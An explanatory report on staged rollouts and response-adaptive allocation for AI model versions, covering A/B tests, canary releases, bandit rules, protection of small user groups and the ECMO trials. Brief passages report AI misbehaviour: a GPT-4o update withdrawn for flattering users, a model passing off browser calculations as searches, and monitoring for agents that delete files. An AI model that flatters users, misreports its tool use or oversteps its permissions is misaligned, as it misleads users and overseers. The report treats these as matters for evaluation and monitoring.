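# Response-adaptive allocation in staged rollouts of AI models: exposure, valid inference and protection of groups at risk

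## What is being asked when a rollout shifts traffic toward the better model?

Response-adaptive allocation changes the chance of receiving each option in an experiment as results come in. Later patients in a clinical trial, or later users in the release of an AI model, more often receive the option that has done better so far. The idea goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, whose rule, Thompson sampling, is now common in online services. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that machine learning has adopted the method widely, but few clinical trials use it and statisticians still argue about its value for patients.

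Many software companies release new versions in stages. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes such a rollout as a sequence of A/B tests, which are randomized comparisons of two versions on live users. The share of people on the new version grows until the company either launches it fully or withdraws it. Starting small limits the damage a faulty version can do, but it also keeps a good version from most users for a while, and these delays add up for a company that ships thousands of changes a year. Using early results to decide how quickly to expand the rollout seems to address both problems.

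Testing on simulated users does not remove the need to expose some real people to a version that may be bad. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, tried such simulation on past experiments from the website Upworthy. A language model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on human readers. Calibrating those answers against human data closed the gap, but nobody has that data yet for a new kind of change.

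### One release under three policies

A hypothetical company's chatbot serves 10,000 people a day for a week, with different people each day and one conversation per person. After each conversation, the company learns whether the person got the help they came for. The current version helps 70% of users, whatever language they write in. A new version helps 54% of the people who write in Vietnamese, who make up 5% of users, and 74% of everybody else. The company does not know the new version's success rates and can learn them only by using it.

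Each version is an *arm* of the experiment, the word trials use for each treatment under comparison. The chance that the next person gets a particular arm is that arm's *allocation probability*. In the notation of Robertson and colleagues, slightly simplified, a response-adaptive rule sets it as

π(k, i) = Pr(person i gets arm k | the assignments and outcomes of persons 1 to i − 1).

In a fixed 50/50 A/B test, π is one half for every user throughout the test, whatever the outcomes. The GitHub Copilot teams at Microsoft compare their models this way. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes drawing a random sample of users and dividing it equally between the arms for a set period, usually at least a week.

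In a preset rollout, π changes according to a fixed schedule. Apple's *Release a version update in phases* describes one that app developers can choose: 1% of users on the first day, then 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% on the seventh. Unless the developer pauses the release, the share increases regardless of what happens to the users.

With an adaptive rule, the company recalculates the split every night from the results so far. Over a week, the new version's share might run 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 95 and 95%. With different luck in the early conversations, the shares would have been different.

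*Exposure* is the number or share of people in a group who get a particular version. The table below shows exposure for the imaginary company. The last two columns compare it with a week in which everyone stays on the current version.

| Policy | People on the new version | Vietnamese writers on the new version | Expected net gain in people helped, all users | Expected loss in people helped, Vietnamese writers |
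|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 50/50 test | 35,000 | 1,750 | 1,050 | 280 |
| Preset 1% to 100% rollout | 18,800 | 940 | 564 | 150 |
| Adaptive rule | 54,000 | 2,700 | 1,620 | 432 |

The adaptive rule helps the most people, as its designers want, but it also assigns the most Vietnamese writers to the version that serves them worse. This is because it follows the overall result, and they account for only a twentieth of that result. If the new version had been worse for users overall, the same rule could have shifted traffic away from it. With the traffic shares reversed, only 800 Vietnamese writers would have been exposed to it. Whether adaptive allocation protects this group therefore depends on whether its interests match the majority's.

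These counts stop after seven days, which makes all three policies look better than they are. If the company then launches the new version, 500 Vietnamese writers will use it each day, and 80 fewer of them will get help. Within four days, that loss will exceed the total loss from the fixed test. What the company learns about the group during the week may therefore matter more than how many of its members it exposes to the new version.

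Exposure also depends on what the company randomizes. The online tutor Khanmigo mostly assigns versions by conversation, according to *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), so one student can get version A in one chat and version B in the next. Under a 50/50 split of conversations, a student who opens five of them has a 97% chance of getting the new version at least once, so sending it half the traffic can expose nearly all students to it.

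### What the same person would have experienced

Lan, a user who writes in Vietnamese, has two *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is what would happen to her with the new version, and Y(0) is what would happen with the current one. Each is 1 if she would get help and 0 if she would not. The effect of the new version on Lan is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because she has her conversation with only one version.

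Averages get around this. The *average effect* is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in the experiment, and a *group-level effect* is the same mean over one defined group. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the identity that ties them together: the average effect is the mean of the group-level effects, weighted by the size of each group. For the chatbot,

0.95 × (+4 points) + 0.05 × (−16 points) = +3 points.

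If every group gains, the average must rise, but the average can also rise when most users are worse off. For example, if four users in ten each save five minutes and the other six each lose two, the average saving is 48 seconds per user.

To estimate an average effect, the company needs two groups of people who differ only in which version they use. Letting users choose would spoil the comparison, since people who seek out a new release are probably not like people who wait for it. (Apple's phased release has this problem to a small degree, as anyone can download the update by hand.) A random draw has no connection with who Lan is or what she wants to ask, so on average it puts the same mix of people in both arms. Ding credits the statistician Ronald Fisher with the point that randomization itself also provides the basis for a statistical test. Because the experimenter knows every way the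 draw could have fallen, she can work out how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one she saw.

A simulation in the same book shows what happens without it. Ding generated 500 patients for whom a treatment does harm on average, with an effect close to −0.5. A "perfect doctor", who knows each patient's two potential outcomes, treats only those the treatment will not hurt. Comparing treated with untreated patients then gives +2.17. When a doctor assigns the treatment by coin flip instead, the comparison gives −0.55, close to the true effect. The perfect doctor harms no one, but anyone who trusted the +2.17 would recommend the treatment to everybody, even though it is harmful on average.

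An adaptive rule still assigns each person at random, with odds that depend on earlier people's outcomes and never on that person's own potential outcomes. But the amount of data each arm collects then depends on how its early users fared, and the standard formulas assume that it does not. One correction is inverse probability weighting, which divides each outcome by the probability of the allocation that produced it.

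### How sure the company can be

Suppose the observed rates in the fixed test match the true rates exactly, at 73% and 70%. The estimated average effect is +3 points, with a 95% *confidence interval* from about 2.3 to 3.7 points. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if one calculates such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them will on average contain the true effect. The 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains it. People with advanced statistical training also get this wrong, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies. The distinction matters here because an unsuitable allocation rule can push the actual share below 95% without changing how the interval looks on the dashboard.

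The *false-positive rate* is the chance of declaring a difference where none exists. At the usual cut-off, a single test comparing two identical versions gives a false alarm one time in twenty. A company that checks twenty groups, none of them affected, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The Copilot teams say they make no adjustment for the number of metrics and candidate models they examine, so their significance levels apply only to individual tests.

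*Power* is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. With 35,000 people in each arm, the company is almost certain to detect a difference of three points. Among Vietnamese writers, with 1,750 in each arm, it would detect a three-point drop only about 48% of the time. The actual drop of 16 points would be clear by the end of the week if the company ran the comparison. It would not be clear after the first day of the preset rollout, because only about five Vietnamese writers would have used the new version by then.

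Both Greenland and colleagues and the Copilot teams warn against reading "no significant difference" as "no difference". The mistake is easy to make with a small group, where a test may find no significant difference only because its power is too low to detect one.

### Three aims that come apart

Deciding whether to shift traffic toward the better model involves three aims. The company wants fewer people on the worse version and estimates it can trust. It also wants, or ought to want, to protect particular groups that the new version may hurt.

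The trials literature has measures for the first two. Robertson and colleagues group them into error rates and power, bias and precision, and benefit to patients. They note that researchers report patient benefit least often, even though it is the usual reason for adapting. One of their benefit measures is the share of patients on the best arm. This measure is based on the assumption that one arm is best for everybody, which is not true for Lan.

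A fixed test can give excellent estimates while keeping half the users on the worse version until the last day. Shifting more users to the better version reduces that exposure but can make it harder to show that the version is better. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated trial with 116 patients in which the Gittins index allocation rule put 87.9% of patients on the better treatment, compared with 50% under equal randomization, but reduced the power to show that the treatment was better from 90% to 23.7%. Low power does not make an estimate wrong, but a trial that helps its own patients without convincing the doctors of later patients has missed much of its purpose.

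This trade-off is not inevitable. In another simulation that Song and colleagues report, with 600 participants, an adaptive design raised power from 74.2% to 85.0% while assigning 58.4% of participants to the better arm, and its false-positive rate stayed near 5%. That design took account of participants' characteristics, used an analysis built to match, and shifted the split far less than the earlier design did. The two simulations differ in too many ways to say which feature made the difference, but they show that no single verdict applies to all adaptive allocation.

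Protecting a group is a further, separate goal. The company could estimate the average effect perfectly under the adaptive rule in the example and still send 2,700 Vietnamese writers to the version that works badly for them. It could instead keep all of them on the current version. This would fully protect them for the week, but the company would have no estimate of how the new version affects them, and they would miss the benefit if it were in fact better for them.

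### Who counts as a group

A group here is any set of users for whom the new version might have a different effect. Age, language, a health condition or a kind of use, such as homework or legal advice, can define a group. Grouping by kind of use is awkward because the same person can move in and out of a group from day to day.

Most companies test only the average effect in their A/B experiments, which cannot show whether users with different characteristics respond differently (Xie and Chen, 2018, *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*). *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) examined thousands of experiments at LinkedIn and found that changes with no effect on average often did affect some users. One feature that looked harmless on average widened the gap in engagement between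 members, and the company cancelled it.

Someone has to name a group before anyone can calculate an effect for it, and *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022), also from LinkedIn, concedes that a company may not anticipate which characteristics matter. Saint-Jacques and colleagues tried to avoid naming groups by using the Atkinson index, a measure economists apply to incomes, to see whether a change spreads a metric more unequally over users. This works for counts such as visits per member, but it would not help Lan. When each person's outcome is either helped or not helped, the index depends only on the overall success rate. At one common setting it equals the share of people not helped, so the new chatbot would lower it from 0.30 to 0.27 and appear to make outcomes more equal.

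Some groups cannot be identified in the data. The company can tell from the text that Lan writes in Vietnamese, but it usually cannot tell that a person asking for a diet plan has an eating disorder. When it cannot, it has no way to calculate such people's exposure or the effect on them. Their outcomes still enter the average in proportion to their number. If they are one user in 200 and the new version fails them as badly as it fails Vietnamese writers, they lower the average by 0.08 points, well within the test's margin of error of about 0.7.

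## How do AI companies release new model versions to users today?

Before releasing a new model version to everyone, a company normally scores it on stored test cases, runs it on recorded or live traffic without showing users the results, and lets its own staff try it. The company then gives the version to a small share of users to catch failures, which is called a *canary release*, and often runs an A/B test. If the results are good enough, it launches the version fully and keeps the old one ready for a rollback. Companies vary the order and leave out steps. The failures each step can catch matter to people like Lan, because users will run into whatever the earlier steps miss.

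### Before any customer uses it

Scoring a model on stored examples, or *offline evaluation*, costs little and exposes nobody to the model's output. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes how Microsoft teams test a model that suggests code as a programmer types. They save a snapshot of the model every 100 training steps and run it on 19 cases that the model must handle well. They put the promising snapshots through four larger benchmarks, then pass a few on to staff and then to live experiments.

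The teams also checked how well offline scores predict what users do by comparing them with live results for the 20 candidate models whose experiments ran to the end. None of the associations they report remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Each phase of the project had at most ten such experiments, so they could have detected only a very strong link, but these results give no reason to skip the live test.

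OpenAI checks a new model before its own staff can use it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its GPT-6 Astra model had to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model stays within the limits people set for it. OpenAI also ran Astra on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on its employees' coding work. Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

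This goes further than the review OpenAI described in May 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists four kinds of check for ChatGPT models: offline evaluations of skills such as math and coding, spot checks by in-house experts, safety evaluations, and a small A/B test. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but most of them dealt with malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It published the list after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and promised that bad behavior would block future launches even when the A/B test had good results.

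Before a release, OpenAI now also tests the new model on recent ChatGPT conversations, a method it introduced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a message from the user, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of unwanted behavior, including sexual content and lying about the use of tools. OpenAI uses the rate of each kind to forecast how often it will occur after release.

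A replay has one advantage over an A/B test. The new version answers messages that the old version has already answered, so neither can look good just because it got easier users. But OpenAI simulates only a single reply, so the replay can show what the new version would write to Lan but not whether she would get the help she came for.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked such forecasts against what happened after release. For behaviors that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming no change. The worst forecast was for how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator and present this as a search.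 The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

OpenAI estimates that the method cannot forecast failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues also had to exclude business and API customers, conversations with attachments, Temporary Chats, and everyone who does not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If people prefer Temporary Chats for health questions, for example, OpenAI will learn little from the forecast about how the new model responds to them.

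In a *shadow deployment*, the new version processes live requests instead of old conversations, but users see only the old version's output. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-week shadow run of a language model that interprets searches on the gaming platform Roblox. The model handled half the requests in under 200 milliseconds and 99% in under 400, and no request failed. The run showed that the model could cope with real demand, but not whether players would like the results, because no player saw them.

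Staff are often the first people to use a new version. The software company GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide* requires a stage in which all employees get the new model, preferably after the team that builds the feature has tried it. GitLab uses the extra requests to find out whether it needs a higher quota from the model's supplier, whether the output needs cleaning up, and whether there are bugs to report.

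People can also notice problems that metrics miss. In the second round of Copilot experiments, two candidates did well on the offline benchmarks of the time and had clean results with live users. Further testing showed that they made suggestions too often, put insertions in the wrong place and duplicated code, so the teams wrote the 19 must-pass cases. But the programmers at GitLab and Microsoft are testing tools made for programmers, while a chatbot company may have no employees who write to its chatbot in Vietnamese.

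### Canary releases and live experiments

In the last phase of its rollout process, when customers get the new model, GitLab recommends gradually increasing the percentage of users who receive it, though its guide also allows switching everyone at once. *Statement 35* of an Australian government standard for AI systems requires agencies to phase in new versions, and suggests either splitting traffic between the old and new versions or starting with a subset of users.

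A small first stage catches failures that are common and easy to see. If the imaginary chatbot company gives 1% of its users the new version for a day, 100 people will use it. A fault that ruins one conversation in twenty will almost certainly affect at least one of them, but a fault that ruins one in a thousand has less than a 10% chance of doing so. The company also has to recognize the fault. A crash leaves a record in the logs, but only the person who asked may notice that a fluent answer in Vietnamese is useless.

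When the company picks the canary users at random, the canary is in effect a small A/B test with an uneven split, and the comparison is fair. But the canary is too small to measure much, so companies run larger experiments.

The Copilot experiments, which split a random sample of users equally between versions, are a well-documented example. Each experiment uses a new sample, a small fraction of the eligible users of Microsoft's code editor, and one arm keeps the current production version. The experiments last between five and fourteen days to reduce the effect of differences between days of the week. The teams also check that each arm ended up with its intended share of users. A mismatch can mean, for example, that one version crashes before it records anything, so the affected users are missing from the data.

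Before an experiment starts, the teams decide which measures the new version should improve. Other measures, called guardrails, must not get worse. These include the number of suggestions that users accept, dismiss or ignore, the amount of suggested code they keep, and the number of users who accept suggestions on at least two different days. To pass, the new version must achieve its intended improvement without a statistically significant decline in any guardrail. It can still fail if the results are too uncertain or if testers dislike it.

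The teams shipped two new models this way. The first combined two older models, and the second also took over the work of a third. The table gives some live results for each, as a percentage change from the version it replaced, with the 95% margin of error.

| Measure | First new model | Second new model |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a suggestion appears | −6.8 ± 2.0 | −11.0 ± 1.1 |
| Suggestions accepted per user | −2.6 ± 9.4 | +4.4 ± 7.4 |
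| Suggestions dismissed per user | +16.0 ± 19.1 | −10.1 ± 9.9 |
| Suggested code kept after five minutes | +1.3 ± 9.6 | −2.4 ± 6.0 |
| Users who accept suggestions on two or more days | −2.5 ± 4.3 | +2.9 ± 2.5 |

The gains in speed are clear, but finding "no statistically significant regression" in the guardrails does not rule out harm. For the first model, the confidence interval for the change in dismissed suggestions runs from a 3% fall to a 35% rise. A stricter guardrail would set the largest acceptable harm in advance and pass a candidate only if the whole interval lay below it. The Copilot teams consider the width of the intervals, but they rely on judgment and publish no such limit.

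The lack of adjustment for multiple tests also matters at this scale. Twenty completed experiments with twelve measures each would produce about twelve significant results even if no candidate had changed anything. The second model's fall in dismissed suggestions is just significant at the usual threshold, but not once the teams divide that threshold by the experiment's twelve measures. The gains in speed remain significant after this correction. The teams also point out that they chose the shipped models using the same experiments they report, which tends to make the effects look larger than they are.

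In these experiments, a "version" includes both the model and how the editor requests and displays its suggestions. Dismissed suggestions rose by 12% when the teams changed only the model for the second release, but fell by 10% when they also changed the editor. One of the editor changes, which stops a suggestion from reappearing after the user has ignored it, cut dismissals by 22% with the model held fixed. A company that tests a model with one interface and launches it with another has therefore not tested the version its users will get.

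Roblox followed its shadow run with a four-day A/B test that gave each arm 10% of the traffic. To limit the risk, Choi and colleagues enabled only one of the new model's functions, which adds search terms to widen the results. The average number of games that a user found through search and played for at least a set time rose by 0.34%. With enough traffic, even an effect this small can be highly statistically significant. But like the published Copilot results, this figure is an average over all users, so it could hide a loss for some group of players.

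### Full launch and rollback

After a full launch, nobody is left on the old version to compare with. If complaints go up the next week, the cause may be the new version or something else, such as students having exams. Keeping a small random group on the old version would preserve the comparison, but if the new version is better, that group would have to wait for it.

Companies can still monitor for problems. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behavior whenever outside users use it with tools, such as a web browser. This monitoring can catch an agent that deletes files it should have left alone. It is less likely to catch a version that helps some people a little less often, because no single conversation looks like a failure.

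*Statement 36* of the Australian standard recommends an automatic return to the last stable version, but only for critical failures that the agency has defined beforehand. People decide how to handle other failures. Returning to the old version also takes time. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to withdraw its GPT-4o update in April 2025. At the imaginary chatbot company, a delay that long leaves 80 Vietnamese writers without the help they came for if the new version receives all traffic, and only about one if it receives 1%. However, the company is much less likely to notice the problem at 1%.

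### Access by trust, by subscription or by request

The best-known staged releases select users by access program or subscription plan rather than at random. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organizations in an OpenAI access program got Astra first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers due to follow within days. A day later, Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Astra was reaching business customers and people on the $100 and $200 monthly plans. According to its release notes, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol in July to eligible paid plans, excluding free and logged-out users.

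Governments may also help decide who gets a new model first. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners while officials approved customers one by one, according to a report in The Information cited in the Tom's Guide article *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch* (2026).

These releases limit the harm people can do to others with a model, whereas a canary limits the harm the model can do to its own users. Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws, so OpenAI gave businesses a head start to fix their own. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. A company that has restricted access to a dangerous model may still know very little about how well the model serves Lan.

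The company also cannot find out whether the new version is better by comparing users who have it with users who do not. Suppose a fifth of the imaginary company's users pay for a subscription. They have learned how to phrase their questions, so the current version helps 82% of them, compared with 67% of free users. The company then releases a new version to subscribers that helps only 78% of them, four points fewer than before. That is still 11 points more than the old version achieves with free users, so the harmful release looks like a large improvement on the company's dashboard.

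Comparing the same subscribers before and after the release removes this difference, but it counts everything else that changed in the meantime as an effect of the new version. Asking users to compare the versions themselves gives even weaker evidence. The Copilot teams surveyed about 200 active users of the second new model, who knew they were in an experiment. Only 25 replied, of whom three thought the suggestions had improved and 22 noticed no difference. Their answers are weak evidence of what the other 175 or so users thought.

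Stages that let people choose their version also bias the comparison between versions. OpenAI's plans from 2025 include an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some models before launch. GitLab lets selected customers stay on the old model if they cannot switch in time. A company can stage access and still compare versions fairly by randomizing within each stage, for example by giving the new version to a random half of subscribers first. The result holds for subscribers, so the company still has to test the version on free users.

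Some systems decide case by case how to handle a conversation. A chatbot might send ordinary questions to one model and questions about suicide to a more cautious one. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more readily with users the company has flagged as a possible risk. Rules like these may protect people, but they make the raw results misleading. If the cautious model gets all the hardest conversations, it will have more bad outcomes even if it handles every one of them better than the other model would. The same problem arises with Ding's perfect doctor, who chose the treatment to suit each patient.

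A company can still test the rule itself by randomly assigning half its users to a system that sends sensitive questions to the cautious model and the other half to a system that does not. Because the assignment is random, comparing the two halves gives a fair test of the rule.

### Do companies shift traffic by results?

The Copilot report, OpenAI's accounts of its reviews, the GitLab guide, the Roblox paper and the Australian standard do not describe a rule that automatically assigns more users to whichever model version has done better so far. These sources cover only a handful of organizations, and a company could use such a rule without publishing it. Li, Mao and Bojinov have proposed an algorithm that uses earlier results to set the size of each stage, but it is for software releases in general.

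*Statement 36* recommends that agencies distribute traffic "dynamically" between the old and new versions during an update. This can look like adaptive allocation, but the aim is to keep the new system from collapsing under too many requests, and the split does not depend on the quality of its answers. It could still distort a comparison of the two versions. If the new version gets a smaller share of traffic during busy hours, more of its users will be people who are online at night.

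User feedback can also change the model itself. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, so they affect how the next version behaves, but the company decides separately how many people will use it.

People at these companies do move traffic in response to results. The Copilot teams tested 24 candidates with live users and stopped four of the experiments early, in most cases because interim results showed clear harm. A rollback works the same way on a larger scale. In both cases, the version later users get depends on earlier users' results, but a person makes the decision and the new version's share drops straight to zero. Even this simple adaptation affects the evidence. The teams leave the four stopped experiments out of their chart of live results, so the chart shows a better set of candidates than users actually received.

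Bandit algorithms are easier to use for choosing headlines or adverts than for choosing model versions. A website's operator learns within seconds whether someone clicked, and may care about little else. Model versions take longer to judge. One Copilot guardrail counts users who accept suggestions on at least two different days, so a rule that recalculated the split every night would start moving users before that result was available. The Copilot teams also say that no single measure can show that a model is acceptable. More frequent suggestions, for example, can lead users to accept more of them while interrupting their work more often. An adaptive rule would need one number to decide which version is ahead, so someone would have to choose in advance how many interruptions an accepted suggestion is worth.

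## How do adaptive rules move people toward the better treatment, and did this help patients?

Suppose two patients have entered a trial, and the one on treatment A recovered while the one on treatment B did not. In a fixed trial, the third patient has an even chance of getting either treatment. Adaptive rules change that chance by very different amounts because their designers had different goals. Baldi Antognini, Frieri and Zagoraiou (2026), in *A General Theory of Nonparametric Response-Adaptive Randomization*, distinguish two main purposes. Some rules favor the treatment that seems better for patients, and others aim for the split that best meets a statistical goal, such as a precise estimate.

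### From two results to the next patient's odds

*Thompson sampling* gives each treatment with the current probability that it is the best one. To calculate this, the experimenter starts with a prior, which sets out how plausible each success rate is before any results come in. A common prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, so A and B start at 50% each. A's success raises the probability that A is better to 2/3. B's failure then raises it to

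Pr(A is better) = ∫₀¹ 2a (2a − a²) da = 5/6.

Here 2a is the updated plausibility of a success rate a for treatment A, and 2a − a² is the probability that B's rate is lower than a. The third patient therefore gets A with probability 83%. If A succeeds again, the fourth patient gets it with probability 90%.

That is a large shift for so few results, any of which could be luck. Peter Thall and Kyle Wathen proposed a way to soften it in 2007. If P is the probability that A is better, their rule gives A with probability

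π(A) = Pᶜ / (Pᶜ + (1 − P)ᶜ).

With c = 0 the split is always equal, and with c = 1 the rule is Thompson sampling. With c = 1/2, the third patient gets A with probability 69%. Thall and Wathen also suggested increasing c during the trial, using i/(2n) for patient i out of n. The third of 200 patients would then get A with probability 50.3%, and the probabilities would shift more for later patients.

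The *randomized play-the-winner* rule, which Wei and Durham proposed in 1978, needs no prior. The experimenter puts one ball for each treatment in an urn, then draws a ball to choose each patient's treatment and puts it back. After a success she adds a ball for the same treatment, and after a failure she adds one for the other. After the two results above, the urn holds three balls for A and one for B, so the third patient gets A with probability 75%. In a long trial, A's share of the balls approaches B's failure rate divided by the sum of the two failure rates, so a treatment that fails half as often as the other ends up with two-thirds of the patients.

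Another family of rules starts from a target for the final split. Let p be a treatment's success rate and N the number of patients who get it. The variance of the estimated difference between the treatments is then

p(A)(1 − p(A))/N(A) + p(B)(1 − p(B))/N(B).

*Neyman allocation* reaches a given variance with as few patients as possible. It makes the number of patients on each treatment proportional to the standard deviation of the outcome, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the treatment's success rate. More patients therefore get the treatment with the more variable results, because it takes more data to measure. The allocation isn't based on which treatment is better, and Robertson and colleagues point out that it gives more patients the worse treatment if the two success rates add up to more than 100%.

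In 2001, William Rosenberger and colleagues also held the variance fixed, but minimized the expected number of failures instead of the number of patients. Their solution makes each N proportional to √p, so it always assigns more patients to the better treatment. Since nobody knows the true rates, the experimenter estimates them as results arrive and adjusts the odds to keep the split close to the current target. In simulations by Rosenberger and Hu, these trials had at least as much power as trials with equal odds, and always had fewer expected failures.

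All these rules use only past results. *Forward-looking* rules, which come from work on bandit problems, also account for how one patient's result can inform the next patient's treatment. Suppose two patients remain, the old treatment works for 52% of people, and nobody has tried the new one. With the same prior as before, the new treatment's estimated success rate is 50%. Giving both patients the old treatment produces 1.04 expected successes. Giving the first patient the new treatment, and the second patient whichever then looks better, produces 1.09. The first patient has slightly worse odds, but the second gains more than the first loses.

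The Gittins index extends this reasoning to a long series of patients, but it chooses each patient's treatment by a fixed rule instead of at random. The forward-looking Gittins index, a randomized version from 2015, assigns patients in small blocks. For each block, it calculates the share of patients that the Gittins index would be expected to give each treatment, then uses those shares as the probabilities for random assignment.

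The choice of rule matters a great deal in a large rollout. Suppose the imaginary chatbot company splits its 10,000 users equally between the two versions on the first day, and the observed success rates match the true ones, 73% for the new version and 70% for the current one. The table shows the share of users each rule would then assign to the new version.

| Rule | New version's share on the second day |
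|---|---|
| Neyman allocation | 49.2% |
| Rosenberger's target | 50.5% |
| Play-the-winner urn | 51.5% |
| Thall–Wathen, c = i/(2n) | 63% |
| Thall–Wathen, c = 1/2 | 98% |
| Thompson sampling | 99.96% |

From the second day on, Thompson sampling would give nearly all 500 people who write in Vietnamese the version that works worse for them. The urn would give that version to about half of them, but only because it hardly adapts.

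Even when patients aren't divided into groups, the treatment with the better average can make more of them worse. In one example from Baldi Antognini and colleagues, outcomes follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.5 for one treatment, and mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.5 for the other. If a score below zero means a patient got worse, 37% of patients get worse on the first treatment and 27% on the second. A rule that favors the higher average would still give the first treatment to more patients. Neyman allocation would too, giving it to 75% of patients because its results vary more.

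### Twelve newborns in Michigan

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, or ECMO, passes a patient's blood through an artificial lung outside the body so that the patient's lungs can rest. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, tested it at the University of Michigan on newborns with failing lungs who, by their criteria, had at least an 80% chance of dying on conventional treatment. They felt obliged to run a randomized trial but did not want to withhold ECMO from half the infants, so they used the play-the-winner urn, starting with one ball for each treatment.

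The first infant drew ECMO and survived. The second drew conventional treatment and died, which made the odds three to one in favor of ECMO. The next eight infants all drew ECMO and survived. The team had planned to stop drawing once it had added ten balls of one type, which happened after the tenth infant. Two more infants then got ECMO without a draw and survived. In total, all eleven infants on ECMO survived, and the one infant on conventional treatment died.

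After the first two results, the chance that the next eight infants would all be assigned to ECMO was 27% (3/4 × 4/5 × … × 10/11), given that every infant on ECMO survived. Bartlett and colleagues conceded that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Three pairs would have cut the chance to 8%.

They nevertheless concluded that the trial proved ECMO improves survival. This depended on their estimate of how many infants would have died without it, because a single control patient gives almost no information about the death rate. Ware (1989) reports in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* that critics also pointed out that this infant was the sickest in the study. An exact test that accounted for the urn allocation gave a one-sided P value of 0.051.

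Ware and a colleague had also objected that the design's false-positive rate was 50%, because the trial always ended by picking one treatment and would have picked the new one half the time if the two were equally good. Berry (1989), in *Comment*, replied that this figure averages over results that never happened. It would still be 50% if equal numbers of infants had received each treatment and every infant had survived on one and died on the other. Berry is right that the 50% does not measure the strength of the actual results, but those results were convincing only to someone who already trusted the hospital's earlier death rates.

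The team also judged success over the short term, updating the urn's odds within days of treatment, when an infant died or the lungs recovered. Three of the eleven survivors later died, two of them from conditions that the doctors had not diagnosed before starting ECMO.

Ware and colleagues in Boston decided that the evidence did not justify routine use of ECMO and ran another trial. At their hospitals, 11 of 13 similar infants had died on conventional treatment in 1982 and 1983. They randomized infants equally, in blocks of four, until one arm had four deaths, and then gave all later infants the other treatment. Of the first 19 infants, four of the ten on conventional treatment died and none of the nine on ECMO did. The next 20 got ECMO, and 19 survived.

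In the Boston trial's conventional arm, 60% of infants survived, far more than the 20% Ware had assumed from historical rates. This supports critics of the Michigan trial, because that trial's argument depended on the same kind of historical rate. But the Boston results also favored ECMO. Berry thought the doctors should never have run the trial, because they already expected more infants to die on conventional treatment. He would have told the parents everything and let them choose.

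A third trial, in Britain, enrolled 185 infants between 1993 and 1995 and stopped early on the advice of its monitoring group. A review, *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for term neonates with severe respiratory failure* (Anthony, 1996), cites a large randomized trial in which 30% of infants died with ECMO and 59% with conventional treatment. The Michigan urn design had favored the better treatment, but its survival rate of eleven out of eleven with ECMO was far too optimistic.

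An equal split of the first ten Michigan infants would have put five on conventional treatment instead of one. At the death rate the team expected, about four of those five would have died, so the urn probably saved lives within the trial. But the result did not persuade enough doctors, and later trials put about a hundred more infants on conventional treatment. A Michigan trial with a fixed split might not have prevented this, because British doctors also worried that survivors would be disabled. Even so, counting only the deaths in the Michigan trial leaves out any harm to later infants that stronger evidence might have prevented.

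### Adapting separately for each group

After the ECMO dispute, few trials used adaptive allocation for about 20 years. The cancer trials that revived it had a different aim, which was to find out which patients benefit from which drug. They sorted patients by *biomarkers*, which are measurable traits such as a mutation in a tumor.

BATTLE compared four treatments for advanced lung cancer in five biomarker groups and judged them by whether the disease was under control after eight weeks. Its statistical model estimated how well each treatment worked in each group, using results from the other groups as well. Patients were then more likely to get a treatment that had worked for people with similar tumors. I-SPY 2 used a similar method for breast cancer, with eight subtypes based on hormone receptors, the protein HER2 and a 70-gene test. REMAP-CAP used Bayesian adaptive allocation for pneumonia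 caught outside hospital, and its investigators later adapted the trial to COVID-19.

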